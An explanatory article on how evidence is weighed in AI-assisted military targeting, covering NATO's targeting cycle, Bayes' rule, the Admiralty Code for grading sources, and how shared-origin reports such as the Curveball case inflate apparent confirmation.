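# Weighing sparse and overlapping evidence in AI-assisted targeting decisions

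## How evidence becomes a targeting decision

In targeting, armed forces choose what or whom to act against, match a weapon or other means to each target, and check the result afterwards. They base the choice on intelligence from informants, aerial cameras, intercepted calls and databases, and AI software now does some of the work of gathering and combining it. The intelligence can be thin, and reports that look separate can come from a single source. Mistakes kill people. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) reports that at least 157 people died when US forces bombed a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. Police forces and immigration agencies face similar problems with evidence when they pick individuals out of a population.

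In a fictional case, a commander has four reports that an armed group stores ammunition in a warehouse at the edge of a town it controls. An informant made this claim to his handler, and two days later an allied intelligence service passed on the same claim. An image analyst saw trucks unloading at night and logged them as consistent with a weapons store. A computer system that ranks buildings by their resemblance to known stores then gave the warehouse a score of 0.87 out of 1.

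The commander may have fewer separate reasons to believe the claim than there are reports supporting it. Suppose the ally got the claim from the same informant, the analyst looked at the warehouse only because of the tip and read the trucks with the tip in mind, and the system's inputs included all three earlier reports. The commander then has somewhere between one reason and two, even though nobody has lied and the reports agree and make a strong case on paper.

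### The targeting cycle

Armed forces take a case like this through a sequence of steps called the targeting cycle. NATO's joint targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (November 2021), has six phases, and a course guide from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff follows much the same order. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, point out that in real operations staffs return to earlier phases and sometimes run phases at the same time.

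The cycle begins with the commander's aim. The North Atlantic Council, which represents NATO's member governments, approves broad sets of targets, and the commander of the joint task force turns political direction into objectives and guidance. No one is judging evidence about the warehouse yet, but the guidance determines what analysts look for, and so which buildings are reported on at all. AI plays little part at this stage so far. Blanchard and Bruun regard its use for setting higher-level aims as more aspiration than practice, apart from the indirect influence of wargames.

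Most of the judging happens in the next phase, target development. Analysts identify and locate the warehouse, describe it, and state its function and significance. Locating it is easy, but to determine its function, they have to judge from the four reports whether it holds ammunition or flour. Intelligence staff then carry out quality control, which NATO defines as an assessment of the accuracy of the supporting intelligence, and coordinate it at least one command level above the task force. If the warehouse passes, it goes on a list of candidates for a validation board. The task force commander or a delegate chairs the board, with support from operations, intelligence and legal staff. The board checks that the target fits the commander's objectives and the law, and also checks the "accuracy and credibility of sources".

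Accuracy and credibility are properties of individual sources, and neither NATO's definition of quality control nor its definition of validation mentions whether the sources are independent of one another. NATO also describes quality control as a way to reach a wider consensus among intelligence staff on what a target is for, but consensus adds little evidence when everyone has read the same four reports. A good analyst would ask where the ally got its claim, though neither definition requires this.

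Blanchard and Bruun cite reports that AI is already used in this phase to nominate and rank targets, for instance by flagging a person whose daily movements correlate with those of existing suspects. Such a ranking affects which targets a user sees and focuses on, well before anyone approves a target.

In the third phase, capabilities analysis, staff work out which lawful means would have the desired effect and what else those means would damage. Certified analysts estimate the collateral damage, the unintended harm to civilians and civilian property. For this they need evidence about who lives next to the warehouse and who is at home at night. Blanchard and Bruun cite some commentators who think AI could improve these estimates, for example by mapping nearby critical infrastructure.

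The commander then decides whether to put the warehouse on the joint prioritised target list, which is a formal order to subordinate commands to engage. By this stage, the commander may be looking at only a summary of the four reports.

During mission planning and execution, subordinate commands and the people who carry out the attack take over the judging. They should cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the warehouse is not a military objective. AI can help them track a target. Blanchard and Bruun mention an Israeli system called "Where's Daddy?", which reportedly tracks a chosen person's phone and notifies the operators when that person reaches a given place.

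Assessment is the last phase. Intelligence staff lead the estimate of the damage, increasingly with AI tools available, and join operations staff in advising whether to strike again. Assessment could also check the evidence that led to the strike, though this is easy to neglect. Destroying a warehouse does not prove that there was ammunition inside. Unless someone goes back to find out, the force never learns whether the informant was right, and his next report will be just as hard to weigh.

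All of this assumes there is time for each step. When a target appears unexpectedly, staff have to develop, validate and rank it within the current operating period, usually 24 hours, and NATO accepts that pursuing a time-sensitive target may involve higher risk. The alliance also wants the whole cycle to run faster. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Next Generation Targeting Helps NATO Move Faster from Information to Decision* (2026) sets a goal of cutting the time to a decision by more than 50%, with AI filtering the data and commanders keeping the judgement. If the time is saved in filtering, decisions may be no worse. But tracing a report to its origin also takes time, and hurried staff may well drop that step first.

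### Software that advises and weapons that select

An AI decision-support system is software that uses AI to gather, combine, rank or summarise information for a person who makes the decision. Decision-support software dates back to the 1970s, when it relied on complex, hand-built decision trees. Newer systems learn patterns from data. One of them is the US military's Maven Smart System. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* cites media reports that Maven was key to the rapid targeting in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran.

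In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) object to lumping different military systems together under one word, and they separate software that processes intelligence from software that nominates targets. The distinction matters for the warehouse because software that picks out trucks in a satellite image adds an observation, good or bad, while software that scores buildings from existing files mostly reworks observations already counted.

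Once activated, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It need not contain any AI, and some people class landmines as autonomous weapons. For Blanchard and Bruun, the practical difference between an autonomous weapon and a decision-support system is how an error causes harm. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter, the attack follows unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. The same machine can serve as either. The US Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage the target the system has selected, and an auto-fire mode, in which the system engages by itself. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the people using a system, not the system itself,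 must comply with the law.

Sources disagree about how much that human step matters in practice. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, examine the reported Israeli use of these systems since October 2023 and argue that the software now takes part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement. By contrast, an article in JUSTICE, the journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, says that the Israeli military confines AI to early intelligence gathering, and that people corroborate the results and conduct a legal review before any attack.

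These accounts are closer than they sound, because nomination is itself an early step. They differ over the later corroboration. The reviewers' agreement with the system counts for much more if they bring evidence it has not already used than if they reread its inputs. Outsiders cannot easily tell which happens. Anna Nadibaidze, who studies military AI at the University of Southern Denmark, told Marijan in *AI in decision support systems* that the software's exact role is not always easy to track, even though humans officially still make the decisions.

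### Bayes' rule in odds form

Probability theory offers an exact way to measure a report's strength as evidence. It starts from the prior probability, which is the probability given to a claim before considering the report. If one in ten warehouses of this sort in the district holds ammunition, the prior probability that a particular one does is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9 (one chance for the claim and nine against).

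The likelihood ratio measures the evidence. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Say the informant would report 60% of the real ammunition stores, and would also report 10% of the ordinary warehouses by mistake. His report has a likelihood ratio of 60 divided by 10, which is 6. Bayes' rule joins the two quantities:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

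Odds of 1 to 9, multiplied by 6, become 6 to 9. Six chances out of fifteen is 40%.

Counting warehouses gives the same answer. Out of 100 warehouses, ten hold ammunition, and the informant reports six of them. He also mistakenly reports nine of the other 90, so only six of his 15 reports are right. Although he is six times as likely to report a warehouse that holds ammunition as one that doesn't, each report is still more likely to be false than true because ordinary warehouses are so much more common. If his tip is the only reason anyone suspected this warehouse, using it to raise the prior and also counting it as a report would count the same evidence twice.

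A second report multiplies the odds again by its own ratio only if the two reports are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, the content of one report doesn't help predict the other. Suppose the warehouse holds flour and the informant has wrongly called it an ammunition store. If the ally has its own source in the town, who has never met the informant and works from different information, the informant's error need not make an error in the ally's report more likely. If the ally relies on the same informant, his error does make one more likely, and the ally's report adds nothing.

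Four conditionally independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 6, would raise the odds from 1 to 9 to 144 to 1, a probability above 99%, whereas four copies of one report would raise the probability only to 40%. To tell which case applies, a commander needs provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from, when, and what people or machines did to it along the way.

### Weak reports, shared origins and too few cases

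Evidence for a target can go wrong in three ways that people tend to confuse. One is that a report can be weak, like a report of trucks making deliveries at night. Ammunition stores take deliveries at night, but so do bakeries. If night deliveries are only one and a half times as common at ammunition stores, the trucks alone would raise a 10% prior to about 14%. An analyst can reasonably use such a report if it is given only that much weight. To get stronger evidence, the analyst needs to look for something that a bakery would not have.

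If the informant's report and the ally's report both carry the informant's one claim, counting them separately greatly overstates the evidence, even if the informant is reliable and the ally careful. Grading each report more strictly does not fix this; someone has to trace the provenance and count the claim once. Other reports overlap only in part. The analyst did see trucks, which the informant never mentioned, but the tip influenced how the analyst interpreted them. Reports that share part of their origin, method or error are weakly independent evidence, and together they provide less support than the same number of independent reports.

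Evidence is sparse when there are too few observations, or too few known cases, to estimate a probability or an error rate closely. The likelihood ratio itself is then uncertain. The figures of 60% and 10% above are invented. A real headquarters would have to take them from the informant's record, and perhaps he has reported on five buildings and someone has checked only two of them. His ratio might be 6, but it might as easily be 2 or 20. At 2, the probability that the warehouse holds ammunition would be 18%, and at 20 it would be 69%. The computer's score of 0.87 likewise means little until someone has compared earlier scores with what was actually in the buildings.

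The usual response to any doubt about the evidence is to ask for another report. That can fix the problem when the evidence is too weak. When the existing reports share an origin, it makes the problem worse if the new report comes from the same source and nobody notices. It also doesn't help estimate an unknown error rate, which requires cases where reports have been checked against the facts.

### Ministers, police and immigration officials

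Some targeting decisions go to civilian officials. NATO's procedure defines a sensitive target as one that needs review and approval at the alliance's strategic level, at national level, or both. The Supreme Allied Commander Europe can approve the target, reject it or pass it up to the North Atlantic Council. Member states can also keep their own check. A national representative at headquarters refers any target beyond their delegated authority to their own country for clearance, and can veto that country's part in a strike. The decision in the capital may fall to a minister. Ministers are further from the raw reports than anyone else in the chain, so they most need staff who have counted those reports properly.

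Police and immigration officials decide whom to stop, investigate or detain. These decisions differ from air strikes in their consequences and the laws that govern them, but the evidence can have the same structure. For example, an immigration officer might open a file on a man suspected of using false documents and find a tip from a neighbour, an entry in a government database and a high risk score from a computer system. If a clerk made the entry from the tip, and the system based its score on the entry, all three rest on the neighbour's word alone, though the officer might reasonably take them for independent evidence.

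## Grading a source and its report

Intelligence staff have usually graded each report by the time a validation board looks at the warehouse. They give it a letter that rates the source and a number that rates what the source reported. British naval intelligence developed this scheme, the Admiralty Code, during the Second World War, and armed forces and police still use it.

Under *AJP-2.1*, NATO's doctrine for intelligence procedures, a source and its report are graded before anyone analyses the report or combines it with others. The letter stands for source reliability, or how far the source can be trusted given its record, access and competence. The number stands for information credibility, or how likely the report is to be true, judged apart from who supplied it. An older NATO agreement, STANAG 2511 of January 2003, defines each grade more fully. The table condenses its text, which Valentina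 Dragos posted to a researchers' forum.

| Letter | Source reliability | Number | Information credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable: tried and trusted | 1 | Confirmed by other sources: certainly from a different source than the information already held |
| B | Usually reliable: successful before, with some doubt in a particular case | 2 | Probably true: independence not guaranteed, but earlier reports make it likely enough |
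| C | Fairly reliable: used occasionally, some confidence | 3 | Possibly true: too little confirmation, but no conflict with the target's known behaviour |
| D | Not usually reliable: more often than not unreliable | 4 | Doubtful: tends to conflict with earlier reports or known behaviour |
| E | Unreliable: used before and unworthy of any confidence | 5 | Improbable: contradicts earlier reports, or conflicts markedly with known behaviour |
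| F | Cannot be judged: never used before | 6 | Cannot be judged: nothing to compare it with |

A probably true report from a usually reliable informant is graded B2. If staff have nothing to compare the report with, the grade is B6. NATO instructs evaluators to judge the source and the report independently. Otherwise, an evaluator might write 2 just because the source is a B, and the reader would mistake one finding for two.

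As defined, credibility mostly measures how well a report fits what staff already believe, which works as long as those beliefs are right. Suppose the file has described the warehouse as an ammunition store for years, and a source reports that families now shelter there. The report contradicts the established pattern, so it gets a 4 or a 5 even if it is true.

Neither half of the code directly shows what access the source had. NATO tells analysts to consider whether the source could have known what it reported, but a reader who sees only "B2" can't tell whether the informant has been inside the warehouse or heard about it in a café.

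### F and 6 mean unknown

F and 6 mean that the evaluator has no basis for a judgement, although they come last in their lists, where a reader expects the worst grade. *Intelligence source and information reliability*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the US Army's wording for an F source as "may or may not be reliable", whereas an E source has a bad record.

Software can easily lose the distinction between an untested source, graded F, and an unreliable one, graded E. Suppose a programmer stores the letters as scores, from 5 for A down to 0 for F, and the commander's screen hides everything below 3. A baker who works across the road from the warehouse comes forward for the first time and says that it holds flour. Staff grade his report F6. The screen hides it, and the database ranks the baker below a man whom staff have caught inventing reports. The screen also hides reports from every other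 first-time source, including anyone with new evidence that the target is civilian.

Giving F a middling score would keep the baker on the screen, but it would still imply a level of reliability that nobody has checked. The software should store F and 6 as missing values, leave them out of any average, and display them as unknown.

People make the same mistake. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, tested 37 US Army captains who were finishing an intelligence course. In one task the captains saw only a report's letter and estimated which number had come with it. Most of them treated the letter as a clue to the number. For an F source, those who did put the chance of a 5 (improbable) at 21% on average, and the chance of a 1 (confirmed) at 9%. They may have thought that untried sources bring worse information, and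 perhaps they do, but the definition of F doesn't imply it.

### What officers and analysts do with the code

Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) examined reports from a US Army field exercise. According to Samet, fewer than half of the reports carried ratings. Of those that did, 87% had a matching letter and number (A1, B2 and so on to F6), and 74% were rated B2. Some matching is expected, because good sources tend to send true reports, and when staff know only who sent a report, the sender's record is their best guide to its truth. But with so many reports rated B2, it looks as though evaluators were using it as a default.

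Baker and Mace then compared grades given by students on an intelligence course with their instructors' answers. The students differed from the instructors about half the time on credibility and much less often on reliability. A flow diagram of simple questions, meant to lead them to the right grade, did not help.

Samet studied the next step, in which an officer reads a grade that someone else has assigned. His captains completed the same exercises twice, two weeks apart. In one exercise, they imagined that the enemy would attack either camp X or camp Y, and decided which attack was more likely from two graded reports. For example, a report graded A3 might point to X and one graded C1 to Y. Across 100 such pairs, they chose the report with the better credibility number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second. Ten of the 37 captains treated the letter and number as independent,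 as the Army's manual told them to. When asked directly, 24 said they could not truly judge the two separately.

The captains also estimated how likely a report was to be true given its grade, averaging 81% for B2 and 60% for C3. They ranked the grades similarly, with an average correlation of 0.89 between two captains' rankings, where 1 would be identical, but they agreed much less on the probability each grade implied. When Samet showed them "fairly reliable" (C) on its own, their estimates ranged from 40% to 80%. A commander can therefore read a C as 80% when the evaluator meant 40%, without either of them noticing.

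More recently, Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023) tested whether one person interprets the same grade consistently. *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy* reports two small experiments in which a total of 57 intelligence analysts judged how likely information with a given code was to be accurate, with some codes shown twice. Their two answers for a repeated code were closer when the letter and number agreed, as in A1 or E5, than when they clashed, as in A5 or E1.

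Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information*, tested this on larger samples of 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 non-experts from Canada and the United States. Participants saw codes with no message attached and used sliders to rate how accurate, informative and trustworthy such information would be and how likely they were to use it. They gave every rating except trustworthiness twice. This time the analysts were most consistent when the two grades differed moderately, as in A3, and least consistent when the grades matched.

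The two results conflict partly because the researchers measured inconsistency differently. People rate an A1 near the top of the scale and an E5 near the bottom, where a second answer has little room to differ from the first. Mandel and colleagues' measure therefore tended to make matched codes look consistent. The newer measure mildly penalises extreme answers, so it may have the opposite bias. When Kelly and colleagues reanalysed the 2023 data with it, moderately different grades again scored best. They regard the original hypothesis as unsettled, which seems right.

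Kelly and colleagues also found that the credibility number dominated ratings less than it had in Samet's study. Analysts rated E1 information as more accurate than A5, but they showed no such difference for less extreme pairs, and ratings of trustworthiness followed the source's letter. Samet's captains were considering a reported attack, which may explain some of the difference between the studies. The non-experts responded much like the analysts, so experience in intelligence work doesn't seem to make people read the code more consistently. Kelly and colleagues note, though, that an experienced analyst isn't necessarily an expert in this code.

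All three teams measured how people interpret a grade. None checked how many reports graded B2 turned out to be true, which is the figure that matters most for targeting.

### Independence inside grade 1

Under the 2003 definitions, staff can grade a report 1 only if they can state with certainty that it comes from a different source than the information already held. Otherwise, the highest grade they can give is 2. The US Army labels grade 1 "confirmed by independent sources". Anyone who assigns a 1 has therefore decided that the sources are independent, and a mistake in that decision makes the grade wrong too.

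In the warehouse case, an evaluator who believes that the ally has its own source in the town will give the ally's report a 1. The commander sees the 1, or perhaps "A1" if the ally has a good record. The code doesn't record the reason for the grade, so nobody later in the chain can see that it depends on a guess about where the ally got its claim. A commander who then counts the informant's tip as a second report counts one man's word twice, because the grade already includes it.

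The definition also requires only a different source, not an independent one. The image analyst who saw the trucks is not the informant, so his report meets the definition, but he interpreted the trucks with the informant's tip in mind. Samet raised a related doubt about several sources that confirm one another by all reporting the same highly improbable thing. They may agree because the story is true or because it has spread among them.

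NATO's later wording defines grade 1 as "completely credible". It no longer mentions confirmation, which was the reader's only hint that someone had judged whether the sources were independent. Staff who learned the code from the older text or the American one may still read grade 1 as meaning confirmed. A standards catalogue now lists NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures* (AJP-2.1, 2016) as inactive, so the wording may have changed again.

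### From a grade to a likelihood ratio

A source's letter grade summarises how often its reports have turned out to be true. To use a graded report in Bayes' rule, staff need a likelihood ratio, which the letter does not supply. The informant's ratio of 6 was his hit rate (60% of the real ammunition stores) divided by his false-report rate (10% of the ordinary warehouses).

In his own district, one warehouse in ten holds ammunition and only six of his 15 reports are right, which makes him a D. Suppose he moved to a district where half the warehouses hold ammunition. Out of 100 warehouses, he would report 30 of the 50 ammunition stores and five of the 50 ordinary buildings, so 30 of his 35 reports, or 86%, would be right, and an evaluator would call him a B. He would be no better at recognising ammunition than before, and his likelihood ratio would still be 6. His grade would change only because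 the base rate did, so a grade earned in one place can mislead in another.

Measuring the ratio takes a different kind of record, one that includes buildings the informant did not report. Suppose engineers later search 70 buildings in the area he covered and find 20 ammunition stores and 50 ordinary warehouses. He had reported 12 of the stores and five of the ordinary warehouses, which gives the 60% and 10% reporting rates. But a source's file normally lists only the buildings he reported, and troops tend to search the places someone has pointed out, so they learn little about the rest. Informants also move away, lose their access or stop talking before a record builds up. If staff have checked only five ordinary warehouses and the informant reported none of them, his measured false-report rate is zero and his ratio is infinite, but five warehouses are too few to make that ratio credible.

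Headquarters could instead pool every report with the same grade. For B2, it would divide the share of true reports that received the grade by the share of false reports that did, which gives the grade's likelihood ratio. Pooling provides a longer record, but it helps only if evaluators use the grades to tell reports apart. In the exercise where 74% of ratings were B2, suppose that half of the rated reports were true. Even if every true report had received a B2, 48% of the false ones would have too. The likelihood ratio could then be no higher than about 2, which would raise a 10% prior only to about 19%.

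The evaluator chooses the credibility number by comparing the report with earlier ones, so the number already reflects them. If staff start from a prior based on those earlier reports and then multiply by a ratio based on the number, they count the earlier reports twice. It is safer to base the ratio on the source's or sensor's own record rather than on the number.

Sensors are the easiest sources to grade. Engineers can test a camera, unlike an informant, on hundreds of vehicles whose identity they already know. NATO bases a sensor's grade partly on the known accuracy of the particular system.

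### Numerical estimates or a shared scale

Samet proposed replacing the code with a single number, the probability that the report is true given everything known about it. Staff would record each source's reliability separately and revise it as reports were checked, perhaps with different figures for different kinds of information. Of his 37 captains, 21 favoured a single scale. He also cited a 1970 NATO letter in which military analysts argued that numbers would suit both manual and automated procedures and mean the same in every language.

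He expected "formidable problems" in getting evaluators to give calibrated numbers, meaning that about 70% of the reports they rated at 70% would prove true. An evaluator with no record to draw on can type 0.70 as easily as B2, and the number will look more exact. Even an accurate single number is a problem when reports overlap, because it combines the source's record with everything else the evaluator knew, and a second analyst who has some of the same information cannot take that part out. The old code, despite its faults, is at least meant to rate the source separately from the content.

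Benjamin Icard proposes an intermediate formal procedure that makes credibility the main rating and then adjusts it for the source's reliability. This is closer to what Samet's captains did than to the doctrine. The procedure would make practice more uniform, but matching how officers weigh grades does not show that they weigh them correctly.

The case for the short scale is that everyone can use it. The cybersecurity training organisation SANS explains that the Admiralty wanted uniform grades so that it could compare reports on the same observation that arrived weeks or months apart. A tired officer can assign a letter and a number in seconds, and an ally can read them without knowing who the source is. *Source Reliability*, a guide for analysts of cyber threats, describes the notation as "not mathematical" and treats it as a prompt for review. The guide also notes that the code is part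 of the labelling scheme in MISP, a software platform for sharing threat data. Other programs can sort and calculate with the code there, even if its users did not intend that.

Officers in Samet's study agreed on the order of the grades, so the code is useful for sorting reports and deciding which to check first. They disagreed on what each grade was worth, so software should not do arithmetic with it. Staff could keep the code as the common label and write the counts beside it wherever they have them, such as "12 of 20 stores reported, 5 of 50 others". For most human sources there would be no counts to write, which is useful for a commander to know.

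### Machine-made and ageing inputs

The code assumes a source that observes something and a report of what it observed. Several inputs to targeting files now fit this badly.

When software finds military trucks in an image, the camera and the software can fail separately. The camera may deserve an A while the detector, trained on desert pictures, mistakes snow-covered trucks for launchers. NATO's rule for sensors suggests grading the camera and detector together on their tested accuracy. But the test conditions have to resemble those where the force is using them. Until someone has tested the pair on local images, it is an F, however high a confidence score the detector gives each truck.

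The source of a machine-translated statement is the speaker, not the software, but the software can change what the speaker said. Suppose a man says on the telephone that "the goods" have arrived at the warehouse, and the software translates this as "the munitions". The reliability letter still describes the speaker, but the evaluator is now judging the credibility of a sentence the speaker never said. The report should state that a machine translated it and link to the recording so that a linguist can listen to the words that matter.

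AI summaries are harder still to grade. A language model that condenses four reports on the warehouse has no firsthand information about it, so staff can't grade its access. If it merges a B2 tip with the baker's F6 denial, no single code fits the resulting paragraph. Each claim in a summary should keep the grade of the report behind it. The worst outcome would be for staff to file the summary as a new report and give it a 2 because it agrees with the reports it was written from.

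Old database entries have grades, but a grade reflects only what was known when someone assigned it. An entry that deserved its A1 can be wrong now because the building has changed hands. Accounts of the Minab school strike also describe an outdated record. Suppose staff recorded a building as an ammunition store and were 95% likely to be right, and that each year one in ten of the remaining stores changes its use and none changes back. After five years, 59% of the stores would still have their old use, and the probability that this building holds ammunition would have fallen to 56%. The probability would fall far more slowly for a bridge, while for a parked truck it might fall that far in an hour.

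An entry's age needs its own mark, separate from the grades for the source and the report. Evaluators could lower an old entry from A1 to C3, but readers would then be unable to tell whether the source was doubtful or the information was old, and so whether to seek another source or observe the building again. The mark should be based on the date somebody last observed the building. Databases often show the date of the last edit instead, so a ten-year-old entry can look new after staff copy it into another system.

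## Reports that share an origin

Each grade describes only one report, so a commander who sees "B2" on both the informant's report and the ally's cannot tell from the grades whether both came from the same man. That can matter more than whether either report deserved a B.

### How reports come to depend on each other

The simplest way for reports to share an origin is copying. An ally hears an informant's claim and passes it on under its own reference number, perhaps translated and shortened. The version that comes back may not share a single sentence with the original, even though nobody has observed anything new.

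Two reports can also come from one human source without either being a copy. Suppose the informant talks to his army handler on Monday and to an officer of the allied service on Thursday. Each officer can truthfully write that he interviewed the source himself. The second interview adds a little, because it may show that the informant has changed his story, but it doesn't protect against an honest mistake or a rehearsed lie.

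If two analysts study the same photograph, any flaw in it can affect both of their reports. Even separate sensors can share a viewpoint. If two drones fly along the back of the warehouse, neither will photograph the bakery's sign on the street front.

Many sources can reuse the same old database entry. If a planning tool, a digital map and an analyst's file all take their description of a warehouse from one entry, their descriptions will match until that entry is changed, even if the warehouse now holds something else.

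Reports can also share a method of interpretation, which is harder to notice because the observations really are separate. If two analysts look at photographs from different nights, but the same instructor taught them both that covered trucks at night mean weapons, their conclusions are not independent. The same is true of two detectors trained on the same pictures.

Deception can mislead sources that have no other connection. An armed group that wants its enemy to bomb a flour warehouse might park military trucks outside it. Reports from a satellite, a drone and an informant would all describe the trucks correctly but give the false impression that the warehouse was in military use. Tracing the reports back would not reveal the deception, because they have separate origins. The error rates that staff measured in normal conditions would not help either, because nobody was trying to fool the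 sensors then.

Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, distinguish sources that share evidence, sources that confer and sources with a shared background. They point out that all three can produce the same pattern of agreement, so a high correlation between two sources is not enough to identify the kind of dependence. What targeting staff should do next depends on the kind. They can trace copied reports to the original, but when two analysts have the same training, staff need the view of a colleague trained elsewhere.

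### Two reports, then three

The informant and the ally are enough to show how much a shared origin matters. The prior is still 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and the informant's likelihood ratio is still 6 (60% divided by 10%). Suppose that if the ally had its own source, that source would also have a likelihood ratio of 6.

If the ally has its own source, whose errors have nothing to do with the informant's, the ratios multiply:

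6 × 6 = 36, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into 36 to 9, or 80%

If the ally copied the informant, the ally's report has a likelihood ratio of 1. The combined ratio is then 6 × 1 = 6, so the probability stays at the 40% that the informant's report gives on its own.

Often nobody at headquarters knows which of these happened. Suppose there is an even chance that the ally copied. It is tempting to split the difference and answer 60%, but that is too high. The right calculation asks how probable it is that both reports would appear, first if the building holds ammunition and then if it doesn't:

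- with ammunition: 0.6 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.48
- without: 0.1 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.055

Dividing 0.48 by 0.055 gives a combined likelihood ratio of about 8.7. The odds become 8.7 to 9, a probability of about 49%.

Counting buildings shows why the answer is so low. Of 2,000 warehouses, 200 hold ammunition. The informant reports 120 of these and, by mistake, 180 of the others. The ally copies his reports on half of the buildings he names, 60 with ammunition and 90 without. For the other half, it relies on its own source, who reports 36 of the 60 with ammunition and nine of the 90 without. In total, 195 buildings have two reports, and 96 of them hold ammunition.

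The ally was copying in 150 of those 195 cases, or 77%. Agreement is a sign of copying because a copy always agrees with the original, while an independent source often doesn't. A commander who thought there was an even chance of copying before the ally's report arrived should think it much more likely after seeing that the report agrees.

| Chance, before the ally reports, that it copies | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of ammunition |
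|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36 | 80% |
| 10% | 20.2 | 69% |
| 25% | 12.9 | 59% |
| 50% | 8.7 | 49% |
| 75% | 7.0 | 44% |
| 100% | 6 | 40% |

Even a small chance that one report copies the other substantially weakens the combined evidence. A 10% chance of copying lowers the estimated probability by 11 percentage points, more than raising that chance from 50% to 100% does. If the ally will say only that its source is "probably" separate, its report should count for much less than an independent one.

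Suppose a contact in the town's police sends a third report with the same error rates. A commander who treats all three reports as independent multiplies 6 × 6 × 6 to get 216, which makes the odds 216 to 9, or 24 to 1. That is a probability of 96%, so only one such warehouse in 25 would be ordinary. But if the policeman and the ally both got the story from the informant, the probability is still 40%, and three such warehouses in five would be ordinary.

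People make this mistake even when the link is visible. Strittmatter, Pilditch and Lagnado (2024), in *Reasoning about (In)Dependent Evidence*, found a mismatch between noticing dependence and allowing for it. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, cite an experiment in which users of a standard analytic technique tended to rate two perfectly correlated cues as independent.

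### Curveball

Circular reporting occurs when analysts receive the same original claim through several channels and mistake the repetition for confirmation. The best-known case is that of the informant codenamed Curveball, though circular reporting was only part of what went wrong.

Curveball, an Iraqi chemical engineer seeking asylum abroad, began telling a foreign intelligence service in early 2000 that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile plants. The service would not let Americans question him, but it passed his statements to the human-intelligence branch of the US Defense Intelligence Agency. By September 2001 the branch had issued almost 100 reports based on them. It did not try to find out whether he was telling the truth, because its officials saw it as a conduit and thought the analysts who read the reports should check him.

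In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies stated in a joint estimate, with high confidence, that Iraq had biological weapons. They attributed their claim about the mobile plants to multiple sources. Three people besides Curveball had described such plants, in one report each. The Defense Intelligence Agency had declared one of them a fabricator in May, but nobody withdrew his report, and by July analysts were using it again. Another of the three took back his claim after the war. The estimate also described Curveball as "credible", apparently meaning that his account was technically plausible, though a minister or senator would naturally have read it as a judgement of the man himself.

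Some of the evidence that people took as confirming Curveball's reliability came from Curveball himself. A CIA memorandum of December 2002 cited, as one reason to believe him, that US contractors had built a working copy of the plant he described. Since the contractors got the design from him, a working copy would have shown only that such a plant was possible. There may also have been no copy, as *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* (Aftergood, 2006) reports the arms control expert Milton Leitenberg's conclusion that nobody built a mock-up and that apparently only drawings existed. The memorandum also cited foreign services that had judged Curveball's core reporting reliable. At least one other service had been receiving his claims, so its agreement was partly an opinion about evidence the CIA already had.

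After the invasion, troops found two trailers, which the CIA cited as probable mobile weapons plants. When Curveball was shown photographs of them, he identified parts similar to those he had described. His story had given analysts a reason to think the trailers were weapons plants, and they then treated the trailers as evidence for his story, relying on his own identification of the parts. Investigators later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for producing hydrogen.

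Before the war, one CIA officer argued that the corroboration established only that Curveball had been to the places he described. She added that he might have got some of his knowledge from public sources. A former employee who made up the weapons claim would be about as likely to describe a building accurately as one who had really seen the weapons. An accurate description therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for the claim about weapons, however many details check out.

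Independent evidence contradicted the informant. Satellite images showed a wall across the route his trailers were supposed to take. Analysts set this aside, speculating that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive the satellites. Iraq had a record of deception, so the idea wasn't absurd. But analysts should not treat images as support when they match an informant's account and as deception when they don't, because then no image could count against him.

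Colin Powell, then US Secretary of State, described the mobile plants to the United Nations in February 2003. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, notes that both major official investigations traced his claim about biological weapons to CIA data that came mainly, and indirectly, from Curveball. A CIA division chief recalled hearing months before the speech that Curveball might be a fabricator, but he did not think it mattered much because he assumed that other reporting supported the case. The CIA finally questioned Curveball in March 2004, concluded that he had made the story up, and withdrew his reports.

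### Estimates that err together

Suppose five analysts use the same overhead images to estimate how many people sleep in the flats beside the warehouse, and each typically misses by 20 people. If their errors were independent, the average of the five estimates would typically miss by about nine. But if the images don't show an inhabited basement, all five analysts will guess too low, and averaging won't correct the error.

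Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out what such estimates are worth. Let k be the number of estimates and r the correlation between the errors of any two of them, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If one estimate has an error variance of s² (the average squared error), the average of all k has a variance of s² × [1 + (k − 1)r] / k. The average of n independent estimates would have a variance of s² / n. Setting the two equal gives:

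n = k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

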